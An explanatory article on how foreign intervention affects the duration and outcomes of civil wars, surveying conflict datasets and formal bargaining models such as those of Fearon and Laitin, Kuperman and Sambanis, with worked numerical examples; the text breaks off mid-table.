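# Outside intervention in civil wars and its effect on duration and outcomes

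## Kinds of intervention and the bargaining account of civil war

A civil war is an armed conflict inside a state, between its government and at least one organised group that wants to take over that government or control a region. Intervention is military, economic or diplomatic action by an outside state or organisation to change the course of a civil war. Foreign powers often send troops, give weapons, pay wages or lend bases across the border, and some send mediators or peacekeepers. An outside power that supports one side is that side's backer. Political scientists study intervention partly because civil wars with foreign involvement often seem to last longer than those without it, and partly because outside support may change who wins and on what terms.

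### Which conflicts count

Researchers use different death thresholds to define a civil war. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research group whose data much of the field uses, includes any conflict between a government and an organised opponent in which fighting kills at least 25 people in a calendar year. It calls a conflict a war only if there are at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. Some studies of intervention use a threshold of 200 deaths over the whole conflict.

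These distinctions give very different totals. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), the program's yearly summary, reports 65 conflicts in 2025 with a state on at least one side, the most since records began in 1946. Only 13 reached 1,000 battle deaths. Eight of the 65 were between states. The other 57 were between a government and rebels within its country, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026).

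The choice of list also changes how long a typical civil war seems to last. *Civil war termination* (Fearon and Laitin, 2008) gives a median of about seven years for civil wars that began and ended after 1945, against less than three months for wars between states. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of 3.5 years for 191 civil wars since 1946 from another list, the Correlates of War. The gap is wider than it looks, because a few very long wars usually pull an average above the median. The same paper reports that a little over half of the civil wars in this period were over within two years, while the longest had gone on for at least 63.

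Part of the difference comes from which small conflicts each list includes. By 2008 the Ethiopian government had been fighting the Oromo Liberation Front for 25 years, with an estimated 650 deaths in all. A list with a low death threshold counts this as a very long civil war, while a list that requires 1,000 deaths in one year excludes it. Death tolls this low are common in the low-threshold data that Clauset and colleagues use, where the median civil conflict killed 684 people in total. Measured duration also depends on how lulls are treated. When Clauset and colleagues trace fighting year by year, they split a conflict in two if deaths stay below the threshold for more than a year. A researcher who counts the same lull as part of the war records one long war instead of two short ones. Any estimate of how many years intervention adds therefore depends on which list it uses.

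### What backers give, and to whom

The most detailed global record of foreign support is the UCDP External Support Dataset, which covers 1975 to 2017. Meier (2022), in *UCDP External Support Dataset (ESD) Codebook*, defines external support as militarily relevant assistance that an outside party gives to a government or rebel group in an armed conflict, with the intent to help it in that conflict. The main forms are these:

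| Form | What counts | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | Soldiers, special forces, pilots and drone operators who fight alongside one side | Military trainers; private military companies |
| Weapons | Gifts, sales at token prices, any sale to rebels | Ordinary commercial arms sales between states |
| Money | Loans, grants or cash for the war | Development and humanitarian aid |
| Sanctuary | Bases, refuge for fighters, supply routes across the backer's territory | Shelter for refugees; borders that a weak state cannot police |
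| Training | Instructors, planners, technical know-how | Experts who operate weapons in combat, who count as troops |
| Intelligence | Maps of enemy positions, satellite images, intercepted signals | Use of the backer's own satellites, a separate category |

Further categories cover equipment and transport, shared military infrastructure, and support that is known to exist but not in what form.

The definition is narrower than the ordinary sense of intervention. It excludes offers to mediate, diplomatic support, humanitarian aid and sanctions. It also depends on the backer's intent. American help to Kurdish forces in Syria, for instance, does not count as support against the Syrian government, because the United States gave it, at least nominally, for the fight against the Islamic State.

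Intervention is one-sided, or biased, when outside support goes only to the government or only to the rebels. It is two-sided when different backers support opposite sides. In Angola, for example, the Soviet Union and Cuba supported the governing MPLA, while the United States and South Africa supported the UNITA rebels. Neutral intervention, such as impartial peacekeeping or mediation, favours neither side.

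In *The Dynamics of Competitive Intervention*, a working paper on rival backers, Han and Keskin (2025) list terms scholars have used for two-sided intervention, including "counter-intervention", "competitive intervention" and "balanced intervention". The word "balanced" can mislead, because it means that both sides have foreign backers, not that the backers are neutral. Foreign involvement in Angola was balanced in this sense, and each of those four governments wanted its own side to win. The dataset's variable for support to "both sides" can also mislead. It marks cases where a single supporter helped both parties in the same year, for example by switching sides partway through. To find two-sided interventions, a researcher has to look for different backers on opposite sides of the same war.

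Using the dataset, Han and Keskin counted 145 civil wars out of 187 (78 percent) in which foreign states intervened. Both the government and the rebels had outside support in 66 wars, only one side had it in 79, and neither side had it in 42. Of the 66 wars with support to both sides, 59 had more than one backer per side. Karlén, Rauta and colleagues (2021), in *Forum*, cite an estimate that almost two-thirds of the rebel groups active since the Second World War had resources from outside states.

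Foreign involvement has grown. *External support in armed conflicts* (Meier, Karlén and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the dataset, found three trends over its four decades: many more supporters, a larger share of support for governments, and a shift towards direct military intervention. Some of the rise in supporters may come from the dataset's practice of counting each coalition member separately, and Meier warns that large coalitions inflate the totals. The shift towards direct intervention is also supported by UCDP's count of internal conflicts with foreign troops, which was higher in 2019 than in any earlier year since the Second World War. The yearly report by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) draws on UCDP data, and its lead author again described "more internationalized conflicts" for 2025.

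UCDP calls a civil war internationalised when a foreign government sends troops to fight in it, so a war in which foreign support is limited to money and weapons does not qualify. Escola de Cultura de Pau, a peace research centre in Barcelona, uses the same word for internal conflicts in which one of the parties is foreign or the tension spills across a border, so the two organisations' counts are not comparable.

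### Why the parties do not simply settle

If a government and a rebel group could foresee how their war would end, they could agree on that result at the start and avoid the deaths and expense of fighting. Many political scientists therefore treat war as a failure of bargaining and ask what kept the parties from a deal that both would have preferred to war.

Suppose control of the state is worth 1. In a war, the rebels win all of it with probability 0.3, and fighting costs each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the rebels and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the government. The rebels prefer any share above 0.2 to war, and the government prefers conceding any share below 0.4, because it then keeps more than 0.6. Both sides therefore prefer any rebel share between 0.2 and 0.4 to war. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is the sum of the two sides' costs. In general, if the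 rebels win with probability *p*, the range runs from *p* minus their cost of fighting to *p* plus the government's cost.

Strength alone, then, does not explain war. If the rebels' chance of winning rises to 0.5, the range moves up to between 0.4 and 0.6 but stays just as wide. Stronger rebels should get a better deal than weaker ones, but neither should have to fight for it. Foreign support that everyone expects moves the range in the same way, even before it arrives.

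Private information is one reason bargaining can fail. Rebel leaders may know what the government does not, such as how many fighters will stay through a bad winter or what a foreign ally has promised. Suppose the government does not know whether the rebels are weak, with a 0.3 probability of winning, or strong, with a 0.5 probability. Both types would accept an offer of 0.4, which leaves the government 0.6 for certain. Only weak rebels would accept 0.2, so that offer leaves the government 0.8 if the rebels are weak and a war worth 0.4 if they are strong. Once the government thinks weakness is more likely than strength, the low offer gives it more on average, but leads to war if the rebels are strong. Asking the rebels does not help, since weak rebels would gain by pretending to be strong.

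The information account explains how wars start better than why they go on for years. Battles show who is stronger, so the two sides' estimates should converge after some months of fighting. Clauset and colleagues observe that such accounts predict that fighting will subside as the parties learn. In their data, yearly deaths in a civil war were about as likely to grow by a given factor as to shrink by it, except that the deadliest wars tended to ease off. This is only mild evidence against the information account, because two sides can agree on who is stronger and still fight hard. But it suggests that something else keeps long wars going, or that something, possibly changing foreign support, keeps renewing the uncertainty.

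The other main obstacle is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able to break it and will want to. Civil wars are especially prone to this because peace usually requires the rebels to give up their army, whereas states that make peace with each other keep theirs and can punish a breach. In the first example, suppose the parties agree on a rebel share of 0.3, in the middle of the range. Once the rebels disarm, their chance of winning a new war falls to, say, 0.05. This is less than the 0.1 in losses that the war would cause them, so they can no longer credibly threaten to fight, and the government can take back the whole 0.3. The rebels foresee this and keep their weapons, so the war continues even though both sides know of a division they would prefer.

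Fearon and Laitin use the same reasoning to explain why rebels nearly always try to take over the state or a region of it. Rebels rarely fight for a policy change and then go home, because the government could reverse it once they did.

Their formal model shows how two well-informed sides can rationally turn down every power-sharing deal. In each period of war one side may win outright; with probability *q* neither does. Fighting costs each side *c* per period. Whoever loses suffers *d* in every later period, which stands for prison, exile or death. At any time the parties can share power instead, but in the model sharing collapses at once. One side seizes everything, with odds that match the shares of office in the deal, and then pays *k* to eliminate the other. Both sides prefer this gamble to war only if

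2*c* ≥ *qd* + *k*(1 − *qδ*),

where *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight that they put on the next period relative to this one. On the left is what a period of fighting costs the two sides together. The main term on the right, *qd*, is what they gain from it: as long as the war is a stalemate, nobody is at the mercy of the other.

Whether the two parties keep fighting depends heavily on the probability of stalemate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let a period in power be worth 1, with *c* = 0.1, *d* = 0.5, *k* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.9. If the probability of stalemate in each period is 90 percent, the right side of the inequality is about 0.46, above the 0.2 on the left, and both parties fight on. If the probability is only 20 percent, the right side drops to about 0.14 and both would rather gamble on sharing power. Slow, low-intensity guerrilla wars are therefore the hardest to settle.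 The model also explains killing without assuming hatred. A rebel group strong enough to fight again cannot credibly promise that it won't, so the winner has a reason to destroy it.

The instant collapse of power-sharing is a strong assumption, which Fearon and Laitin themselves call "stark". Much also depends on *k*. Where rebels can retreat into mountains or hide among a loyal population, eliminating them is too hard to be worth the winner's effort, so a shared government can last.

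### The hazard of termination

The stalemate probability determines the hazard of termination, which is the rate at which ongoing wars end at a given moment. Many statistical studies of war duration estimate this hazard. If neither side wins in 90 percent of periods, one in ten ongoing wars ends in each period, and the average war lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 periods.

Suppose 100 wars start on the same day and 20 end in the first year. The hazard, which is the share of ongoing wars that end in a given year, is 0.2. If 16 of the remaining 80 end in the second year, the hazard is still 0.2, even though fewer wars ended. If it stays there, the average war lasts five years, and about 33 of the 100 are still going after five years. If foreign support halves the hazard to 0.1, the average rises to ten years, and about 59 wars are still going after five.

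Studies usually report a percentage change in the hazard, and the same percentage can mean very different amounts of time. Cutting an annual hazard of 0.2 by 30 percent lengthens the average war from five years to about seven. The same cut to a hazard of 0.05 lengthens the average from 20 years to more than 28. Hazards also change as a war goes on, so these conversions are rough.

Researchers work with hazards rather than plain averages because some wars are still in progress when the data stop. A hazard model can use the years these wars have already lasted, even though their final length is unknown. Dropping them would exclude many of the longest wars. However, a simple hazard model counts a rebel victory, a peace agreement and a conflict that merely falls below 25 deaths a year as the same kind of ending.

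## Formal models of bargaining when support is expected

Rebels and governments often have to decide whether to settle before either knows if a foreign power will intervene. Formal models add this outside actor to the bargaining account and show how expecting it to help one side affects what both sides demand and when they fight.

### Help that both sides foresee

In the earlier example, the rebels would win a war with probability 0.3, each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, and the bargaining range runs from 0.2 to 0.4. If a backer would join the rebels with probability *q* and raise their chance of winning to 0.6, their overall chance becomes 0.3 + 0.3*q*. At *q* = 0.5 this is 0.45, and the bargaining range moves to between 0.35 and 0.55. The rebels now reject offers they would have accepted before, but the government will also concede more because it is more likely to lose a war. The range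 remains 0.2 wide whatever the value of *q*.

Cetinyan (2002), in *Ethnic Bargaining in the Shadow of Third-Party Intervention*, applied this kind of reasoning to ethnic minorities. The model includes a state, a minority, and an outside power that may help the minority, each of which anticipates what the others will do. A minority that is likely to receive help is in a stronger position, so the state has to treat it better. Expected help therefore changes how the state treats a minority but not how likely the minority is to rebel, because the better treatment offsets its greater strength. The model also implies that outsiders should not help the worst-treated minorities most, since a state that expects a group to receive help will already have made concessions to prevent it.

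Cetinyan tested these predictions on Minorities at Risk, a data set on the position and political activity of ethnic groups around the world, and found support for them. Weak groups mobilise and rebel about as often as strong ones. This fits the model, but the same result would also appear if the data measured strength badly. Later work is less favourable to the model. *Ethno-nationalist Triads* (2009), a study of Eurasia and North Africa, found that having ethnic kin abroad who might help raises the risk of conflict, mainly where the excluded minority is relatively large.

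The prediction about treatment also conflicts with Han and Mylonas's argument that a state is likely to accommodate a minority whose patron is an ally and to repress one whose patron is an enemy. In the example above, any backer that raises the rebels' chance to 0.6 gets them the same better offer, whether it is the government's ally or enemy. A real government may regard a concession to an enemy's clients as a concession to the enemy, and the example leaves out that drawback.

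Şafak (2014), in *Dynamics of Civil War under the Threat of Third-Party Intervention*, points out that Cetinyan's result also depends on complete information. The state and the minority can both work out beforehand whether the outside power will intervene and with what effect. The example shows that a weaker assumption is enough, because nobody in it knows whether the backer will intervene and the two sides only have to agree on the probability.

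### Aid that pays for the fighting, and estimates that differ

So far the backer has affected only each side's chance of winning. Real backers also pay wages, replace lost weapons and shelter families. Suppose the rebels expect their backer to cover, on average, 0.08 of the 0.1 that the war would cost them. With *q* still at 0.5, they now accept nothing below 0.43. The government's limit stays at 0.55, so the range of settlements both sides would accept narrows from 0.2 to 0.12.

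A deal still exists, but the government is more willing to risk losing it, because the subsidy raises the minimum offer rebels will accept without making war any worse for the government. In the earlier example, the government could not tell whether the rebels were weak, with a 0.3 chance of winning, or strong, with a 0.5 chance. It would gamble on a low offer only if it thought they were more likely to be weak. With the subsidy, weak rebels accept 0.28 and strong ones 0.48. The safe offer now leaves the government 0.52. The low offer leaves it 0.72 if the rebels are weak, and a war worth 0.4 if they are strong. The government therefore does better by gambling when the probability that the rebels are weak exceeds 37.5 percent, down from 50 percent without the subsidy.

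A subsidy above 0.2, the two sides' joint cost of fighting, would leave no bargaining range, even if neither side had private information. The rebels would demand more to settle than the government would be willing to offer. This applies only to aid that stops when the fighting stops. If the backer paid the same sum in peacetime, the subsidy would not change the range.

In *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues model how expected intervention affects decisions to arm, negotiate and fight. They find that making war less destructive for all sides raises the probability of conflict.

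The two sides may also disagree about the odds of help. Suppose the backer has privately promised the rebels support, so they put *q* at 0.9, while the government has heard only denials and puts it at 0.1. The rebels think they would win with probability 0.57 and hold out for at least 0.47. The government thinks they would win with probability 0.33 and will not go above 0.43, so no settlement is acceptable to both. Without a subsidy, the two estimates of *q* must differ by more than two-thirds to rule out a settlement. If the backer also pays the 0.08, a difference of more than 0.4 is enough.

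### Support that will not last

Outside backers lose interest, change governments or run out of money. When both sides expect support to end, that expectation can cause a war even if they agree about everything else.

Suppose the prize is now worth 1 in every period, and each side values the next period at 0.9 of the present one. Holding the prize forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A war permanently decides who holds the prize and reduces each side's payoff by 1. The rebels would win with probability 0.6 if they fought today with their backer's help. The backer will be gone next period, and the rebels' probability of winning will fall to 0.3.

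War today is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to the rebels. War next period would be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, so from then on the government would need to offer them no more than 2. To keep the peace today, it can at most hand over this period's whole prize. The rebels would then get 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, well below 5, so they fight while the support lasts.

War leaves both sides worse off than a lasting division worth 6 to the rebels and 4 to the government. The government gets 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 from war and the rebels get 5, a total of 8 out of a possible 10. But once the backer has gone, war is worth 6 to the government, so it will no longer accept 4. The rebels know this. Even if they expected the government to concede 4 next period, the most it would give up rather than fight, peace would bring them only 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, less than the 5 they get from war.

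This is a commitment problem in which the backer's departure weakens the rebels, as disarmament did in the earlier example. The temporary boost does not have to be large. If the government will offer only the minimum later, the rebels fight today whenever support raises their chance of winning above 0.38. A longer guarantee only postpones the problem, because the rebels face the same choice in its last period. Permanent support would not cause this war, since the rebels could expect next year's deal to be as good as this year's.

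When support has yet to arrive, the government is instead tempted to attack before it does. Suppose the rebels would win with probability 0.3 now but 0.6 once a backer joins them next period. War now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to the government. If it waits, the rebels will be able to demand 5, which leaves the government at most 5. Even if the government keeps all of this period's prize, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. It therefore attacks now, because the rebels cannot credibly promise to accept less than 5 once the backer joins.

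Kydd (2017), in *Subsidizing Rebels, Taxing Atrocities*, argues that the fear of later betrayal has a more general effect. He starts from a result by the political scientist James Fearon, which underlies the fixed width in the first example. In the standard model, where one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the balance of power does not affect the likelihood of war if both sides are risk-neutral. Risk-neutral parties value a 30 percent share exactly as much as a 30 percent chance of everything. Kydd doubts that the parties to civil wars are risk-neutral. People who start rebellions have chosen a small chance of success over a safer life. Both sides also suspect that a compromise will leave them open to exploitation, which makes it little better than defeat.

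If Kydd is right, support that brings weak rebels up to parity makes war more likely. Suppose distrust reduces the joint value of a 30–70 split by 0.15 and that of an even split by 0.25, while war would reduce the two sides' joint value by 0.2. They would accept the 30–70 split but fight rather than share equally. How far this applies is a matter of judgement. The point about character is more convincing for the founders of a rebellion than for the cautious people who join once it seems likely to win.

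### The moral hazard argument

The best-known claim that expected support causes wars concerns humanitarian rescue. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly endorsed a "Responsibility to Protect" populations from genocide and ethnic cleansing. Kuperman (2008), in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, argues that expectations of this kind bring about some of the killing that they are meant to prevent. In economics, moral hazard means that protection against a risk encourages people to run it, as when owners of insured cars park them in less safe places. Kuperman's argument has five premises:

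1. When states massacre or expel an ethnic group, they are usually retaliating for an armed challenge by some of its members. Kuperman cites a count by Barbara Harff and Ted Gurr in which the victims' group had challenged the state in 30 of 44 episodes between 1943 and 1988.
2. Groups with grievances rarely rebel. Of 268 disadvantaged groups that Gurr identified in 1995, only 22 were in violent rebellion on at least an intermediate scale.
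3. The prospect of rescue lowers the expected cost of rebellion and makes success more likely. It does not have to be certain to have this effect.
4. Some leaders therefore rebel who otherwise would not. Some are merely reckless, while others attack state officials in order to provoke reprisals against their own people and so draw in foreign forces.
5. Rescue usually comes too late, or is too weak, to prevent the reprisals.

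The prospect of rescue therefore causes some massacres that would not otherwise have happened. *Mitigating the Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, a companion paper by Kuperman, adds a feedback effect in which each rebellion that succeeds with foreign help encourages others.

Şafak gives two reasons, drawn from earlier work by Dane Rowlands and David Carment, why interveners do not abandon rebels who provoke a massacre. Outsiders may be unable to tell who was responsible for the violence, and they may be unable to protect civilians without also rewarding rebel leaders. Şafak's own model allows for deliberate provocation. In it, a third party intervenes and compensates the rebels if the government's violence passes a certain level. When the rebels stand to gain enough from an intervention, they raise their demands to provoke more violence.

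The moral hazard argument is weakest in its account of the government. If both sides expect a rescue, the government should concede more, as it does in the first example when *q* rises. This objection follows from Cetinyan's reasoning, and the political scientist Arman Grigoryan raised it in 2005. As Şafak summarises it, a government that can see a public threat of intervention should take the likely losses into account and act accordingly, so the threat changes the settlement and not the level of violence. According to Sambanis, Skaperdas and Wohlforth (2017), in *External Intervention, Identity, and Civil War*, the political scientist Harrison Wagner went further and argued that a credible promise of intervention should make war less likely, because it removes uncertainty between the two sides. Kuperman's premises explain why rebels become bolder, but bolder rebels may get a better deal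 without a war. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay describe the same ambiguity in research on military alliances, where a protected state bargains more aggressively and the result may be a war or only a different settlement.

Kuperman accepts that something is missing. Rescue has to be likely enough to set off a rebellion, yet not likely enough to restrain the state, and he offers six possible explanations:

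- one or both sides believe what they would like to believe;
- honest uncertainty about intervention leads both to expect victory;
- both see compromise as a loss, and gamble to avoid it;
- leaders gain personally from refusing a deal that would be good for their side;
- the state fights one group to deter others;
- one side does not act strategically at all.

The moral hazard argument needs both an obstacle to agreement and an assumption that keeps the government's concessions from growing as fast as the rebels' demands. If the obstacle would have caused a war even without any prospect of rescue, that prospect is not the cause.

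In the simplest case, the government ignores the backer and never concedes more than 0.4. The rebels' minimum is 0.2 + 0.3*q*, where *q* is the chance of help, so war follows once *q* exceeds two-thirds.

A government's wish to deter other groups can have the same effect, but only if large concessions do more damage than small ones. Suppose that for every 0.1 the government concedes to these rebels, it loses a further 0.075 to others who copy them. If the rebels have no backer, the government will concede up to about 0.23, which is still more than the 0.2 they require. At *q* = 0.5 its limit rises to about 0.31, which is less than the 0.35 the rebels now require. A fixed amount of damage for any concession, however small, would narrow the range of acceptable deals equally with and without a backer, so it would not support Kuperman's argument.

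The prospect of rescue may also change how a government fights. Kuperman describes two opposite reactions. Some governments keep their violence below the level they expect would trigger intervention, while others escalate, hoping to finish off the rebellion before outsiders can act. Escalation can be rational, as in the example of the backer who arrives next period. Sambanis and colleagues cite two related models of anticipated help for a minority. Such help leads the government to arm more heavily in Atsu Amegashie's model and can push it into greater violence in Grigoryan's 2010 model.

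Promising rescue may still do more good than harm. Kydd and Straus (2013), in *The Road to Hell*, weigh the benefits and harms in a model where the government and the rebels bargain first. If they fail to agree, the government chooses how many atrocities to commit, and a third party then decides whether to intervene. A promise to intervene can deter atrocities, but it can also encourage rebellion, because it strengthens the rebels and makes war less costly for them. Kydd and Straus find that this harm is smaller when the third party is relatively neutral and when decision-makers bear other costs. In the running example, if rescue would spare the rebels 0.08 of the cost of war, a penalty of 0.08 on leaders who choose war would restore the bargaining range to its full width. Kydd and Straus conclude that, with institutions designed along these lines, firmer commitments to intervene would reduce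 the expected level of atrocities.

Neutrality is the harder condition to meet. Governments commit many atrocities in order to win, so anyone who stops them helps the rebels to some extent, as Kydd acknowledged in his 2017 paper. He therefore distinguishes unconditional aid to rebels, which they receive however the government behaves, from penalties imposed on the government for atrocities. In his model, unconditional aid leads the government to kill more civilians to make up for its lost advantage. Penalties reduce the killing, although they also strengthen the rebels somewhat and encourage them to keep fighting. They do the most good when atrocities have little effect on who wins and the rebels care little about civilian deaths, because sparing civilians then gives the rebels little extra reason to fight.

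The follow-up model in Kydd (2022), *Penalizing Atrocities*, has the same trade-off, with penalties making war more likely but still potentially lowering the expected level of atrocities. In an invented example, penalties raise the chance of war from 20 to 30 percent but cut civilian deaths in a war from 10,000 to 5,000, so expected deaths fall from 2,000 to 1,500. If penalties cut deaths in a war only to 8,000, expected deaths would rise to 2,400.

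A policy of never intervening can also lead to conflict, because a party with nothing to fear from outsiders may attack. *Interventions and Conflict Incentives* (2009) treats this as a problem of insufficient deterrence. It finds that the best policy may sometimes be to intervene at random, because certain intervention would give those who benefit from it a reason to start a conflict. Random intervention would only work, though, if both sides thought it about equally likely.

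### Expected help for the government

Now suppose that the backer is an ally of the government, and that its expected help would cut the rebels' chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.1. The bargaining range shifts to 0 to 0.2. The rebels now expect to gain nothing from war, so the government can keep the whole prize without provoking one.

The alliance's effect on the group depends on whether the government changes its terms. Suppose that before the alliance the government gave the group a share of only 0.1. The group could expect 0.2 from a war, so it had reason to rebel. If the share stays at 0.1, the alliance deters the rebellion and leaves the group no worse off than before. But the government can also use its new security to cut the share to zero, and the group still will not fight. The same support can therefore be used for deterrence or repression, and someone who counted only wars would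 consider both a success.

Sambanis and colleagues raise this possibility in a footnote. They are convinced by a David Cunningham study, which found that countries with substantial American military and political support were less likely to face violent challenges. They add that the lower risk of war might come with more repression or more violence against civilians.

An ally that also pays for the war makes the government less willing to compromise. If it covers 0.08 of the government's costs, the most the government will concede drops from 0.2 to 0.12. The moral hazard argument therefore applies to governments as well as rebels, although most of the literature on it concerns the rescue of minorities.

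### Promises that only victory can redeem

In the models so far, outside support mostly alters a conflict that already exists. Sambanis and colleagues ask whether outside support can start a conflict. Their model has a government that represents one ethnic group and a region that belongs to another. The region may accept the status quo or rebel. If it rebels, both sides choose how much to spend on arms. The government then offers a division of the contested income, and the region either accepts the offer or goes to war.

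A foreign sponsor can promise aid, investment or trade worth *S* to the region if it wins autonomy. Autonomy would also free the region's people from a sense of alienation under the other group's rule. Call this burden *D*. It grows with the cultural distance between the groups and with the size of the region's population. If *F* is what war costs each side, apart from arms, and *p* is the rebels' chance of winning, war can follow a rebellion only when

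2*F* < *p*(*S* + *D*).

The left side is the value the war destroys, and the right side is the value it can be expected to create. In this model, the sponsor's money and the end of alienation come only with a rebel victory. A settlement can divide the contested income but cannot provide the money or end the alienation. If those two benefits are worth enough, no division of the income will satisfy both the government and the rebels.

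The rebels' chance of winning is their share of total military effort, and this too depends on the sponsor. Let *Y* be the contested income, and let *c*<sub>G</sub> and *c*<sub>R</sub> be what a unit of military effort costs the government and the rebels. When both expect war,

*p* = *c*<sub>G</sub>(*Y* + *S* + *D*) / [*c*<sub>R</sub>*Y* + *c*<sub>G</sub>(*Y* + *S* + *D*)].

The government fights for *Y* alone, while the rebels fight for *Y* + *S* + *D*. A promise of aid after victory therefore makes the rebels try harder and raises their chance of winning, even before the sponsor sends anything. Training and equipment also raise that chance by lowering *c*<sub>R</sub>.

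Finally, the region rebels only if this leaves it better off than the status quo, which requires

*p*²(*Y* + *S* + *D*) + *M* − *R* > *F*,

where *R* is the income that the region already receives and *M* is any payment from the sponsor for rebelling, whatever the outcome. The square takes account of what the rebels spend on arms.

Some invented numbers show how these conditions work together. Let *Y* = 1, *F* = 0.1, *D* = 0.1 and *R* = 0.2, and let military effort cost the rebels twice as much as the government. (The rebels' chance is slightly lower if both sides expect to settle, but this does not change the results here.)

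| Sponsor's offer | Rebels' chance in a war | Left side of the rebellion condition (must exceed 0.1) | Right side of the war condition (must exceed 0.2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | −0.06 | 0.04 | No rebellion |
| 0.2 for rebelling | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.04 | Rebellion, then settlement |
| 0.6 on autonomy | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.32 | Rebellion, then war |

Paying a region to rebel is enough to start a revolt, but the parties then settle. A promise of outside support tied to autonomy leads to war, because the region would forfeit that support by settling.

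The government's sponsor has fewer ways to influence events. General subsidies to the government do not affect the region's decision, and making aid to a sovereign government conditional on victory in a civil war would be awkward. The sponsor can lower the government's military costs, which reduces the rebels' chance of winning. It could also reward the government for settling without a fight, but this would give the region a reason to rebel to get a better settlement.

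Direct evidence for the model is hard to find because data sets record intervention only once a conflict is under way. Sambanis and colleagues therefore also use case histories. They report that in Moldova, the Slavs of the Dniestr region fought after Russia's 14th Army firmly committed to support them, while the Gagauz, who also wanted independence but expected little outside help, came to terms with the government. The comparison is suggestive, but the two regions also differed in other ways.

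The paper describes outside intervention as necessary for rebellion and civil war, but its equations do not require it. The paper also acknowledges that enough alienation alone can cause war. In the example, if *D* rises from 0.1 to 1, the region rebels and goes to war without a sponsor. Intervention is necessary only where the region's people would not gain enough from autonomy itself to fight for it.

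Sambanis and colleagues also stress that war can occur in their model without private information or a commitment problem. This result depends on their assumption that the two sides cannot negotiate autonomy. If they could, the region would collect the sponsor's 0.6 without a war and could share the gain with the government, leaving both better off than if they fought. Governments often refuse to discuss secession, but one likely reason is that the region could stop sharing the gain once it was independent.

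## Formal models of wars that outside powers have joined

The bargaining models above end when fighting starts. Other models describe how outside support affects the length and result of a war already in progress. The main disagreement is about what happens when outsiders help the weaker side and so even up the fight. Several models imply that this makes the war longer, but according to an influential argument about mediation, an even and painful fight leads the parties to negotiate.

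### Shocks that break a stalemate

Fearon and Laitin's model of why two sides may turn down every power-sharing deal also describes how foreign support affects a war. They interpret each side's chance of outright victory in a given period mainly as the chance that an outside power will change its policy. The government may win because it gains a new ally or the rebels lose their backer. A collapse of morale or a lucky battle can also bring victory.

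If each side has a 5 percent chance of victory per period, the probability of stalemate, *q*, is 0.9, and the average war lasts 10 periods, as in the earlier example. If both sides have backers who replace lost fighters and weapons, and each side's chance of victory drops to 2 percent as a result, *q* rises only to 0.96, but the average war lasts 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25 periods.

A high probability of stalemate also makes a deal harder to reach. By the inequality given earlier, the two sides try to share power only if

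2*c* ≥ *qd* + *k*(1 − *qδ*),

where *c* is each side's cost of fighting per period, *d* the loser's suffering per period, *k* the cost of eliminating the loser and *δ* the weight on the next period. Suppose that *c* = 1, *d* = 3, *k* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.9, and that control of the government brings benefits of 10 per period. At *q* = 0.9 the right side is about 2.8, more than the 2 on the left, and both sides fight on. At *q* = 0.5 it is about 1.8 and they try to share power. The switch comes at *q* = 0.59, so in this example the parties share power only if the war would otherwise last less than two and a half periods on average.

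Even then, the range of deals both sides would accept is narrow. If the two sides are equally likely to win and *q* is 0.5, both prefer power-sharing to war only when the rebels' share is between about 46.3 and 46.6 percent. The rebels' share in this range is below half because the government keeps collecting its 10 per period while the war goes on.

The benefits of office do not appear in the inequality, because one side or the other receives them in every period whether the parties fight or share. They do help determine whether the rebels' threat to fight is credible. At *q* = 0.9, rebels who would otherwise get nothing will fight if their chance of victory in each period is just over 3 percent, even though the government's is just under 7 percent. The benefits also affect whether the side that wins when a deal fails would destroy the loser. With equal chances of victory, a victorious government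 in this example would do so unless its losses from doing so exceeded the value of three and a half periods' benefits.

Fearon and Laitin show that the war depends on three promises all lacking credibility: that neither side will seize all power after a deal, that a side that does will spare the other, and that a spared loser will not return to war. An outside power that could guarantee any one of these promises would make a peaceful arrangement possible.

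Their main prediction about backers is that changes in foreign support matter more than its presence. A war without any foreign support and a war with strong backers on both sides can have the same *q*, and so the same expected length. Either war ends when a shock occurs, and the arrival or departure of a backer is a large shock. Fearon and Laitin's case narratives fit this prediction, since 15 of the 23 finished wars in their random sample ended partly because of a change in foreign support.

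In the model, however, these changes come at random. A real backer may abandon a side because that side is already losing, so its departure may not fully explain the defeat. Fearon and Laitin think a backer is less likely to join a side that would have won anyway, since it would be spending resources on a victory it would get without them. The model also does not cover wars in which the parties fight for years and then compromise. Fearon and Laitin suggest a variant for these wars, in which the government learns by fighting how hard the rebels are to eliminate.

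### Outsiders who rescue the losing side

Another simplification is that the outcome of one battle does not affect the odds in the next. Levine and Modica (2017), in *Intervention and Peace*, assume instead that each victory makes the next one easier. Two sides fight over a region divided into units of land, and at most one unit changes hands per period. Each side's power grows with the land it holds, including the people and factories on it. Without outsiders, one side usually takes the whole region fairly quickly and then keeps it for a long time.

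Outsiders can prevent this by joining whichever side is close to defeat, so gaining territory does not weaken an enemy if it brings in the enemy's allies. In September 1950, North Korea had almost conquered the South when an American-led United Nations force landed and drove the northern army back. That success brought China into the war on the northern side, and the result was a stalemate.

The outcome depends on how early outsiders intervene. In a region of 11 units with two equally strong sides, a side without help cannot lose land while it holds at least eight units. Outsiders join any side that falls to a certain threshold and leave once it recovers. With their help, a side can keep its land and gain more, unless it has only one unit left.

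| Outsiders step in when a side is down to | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | Help comes too late, and the other side takes everything |
| 2 units | The weaker side wins back a third unit, loses its help and falls back to two |
| 3 units | Each side's holding swings between three and eight units |
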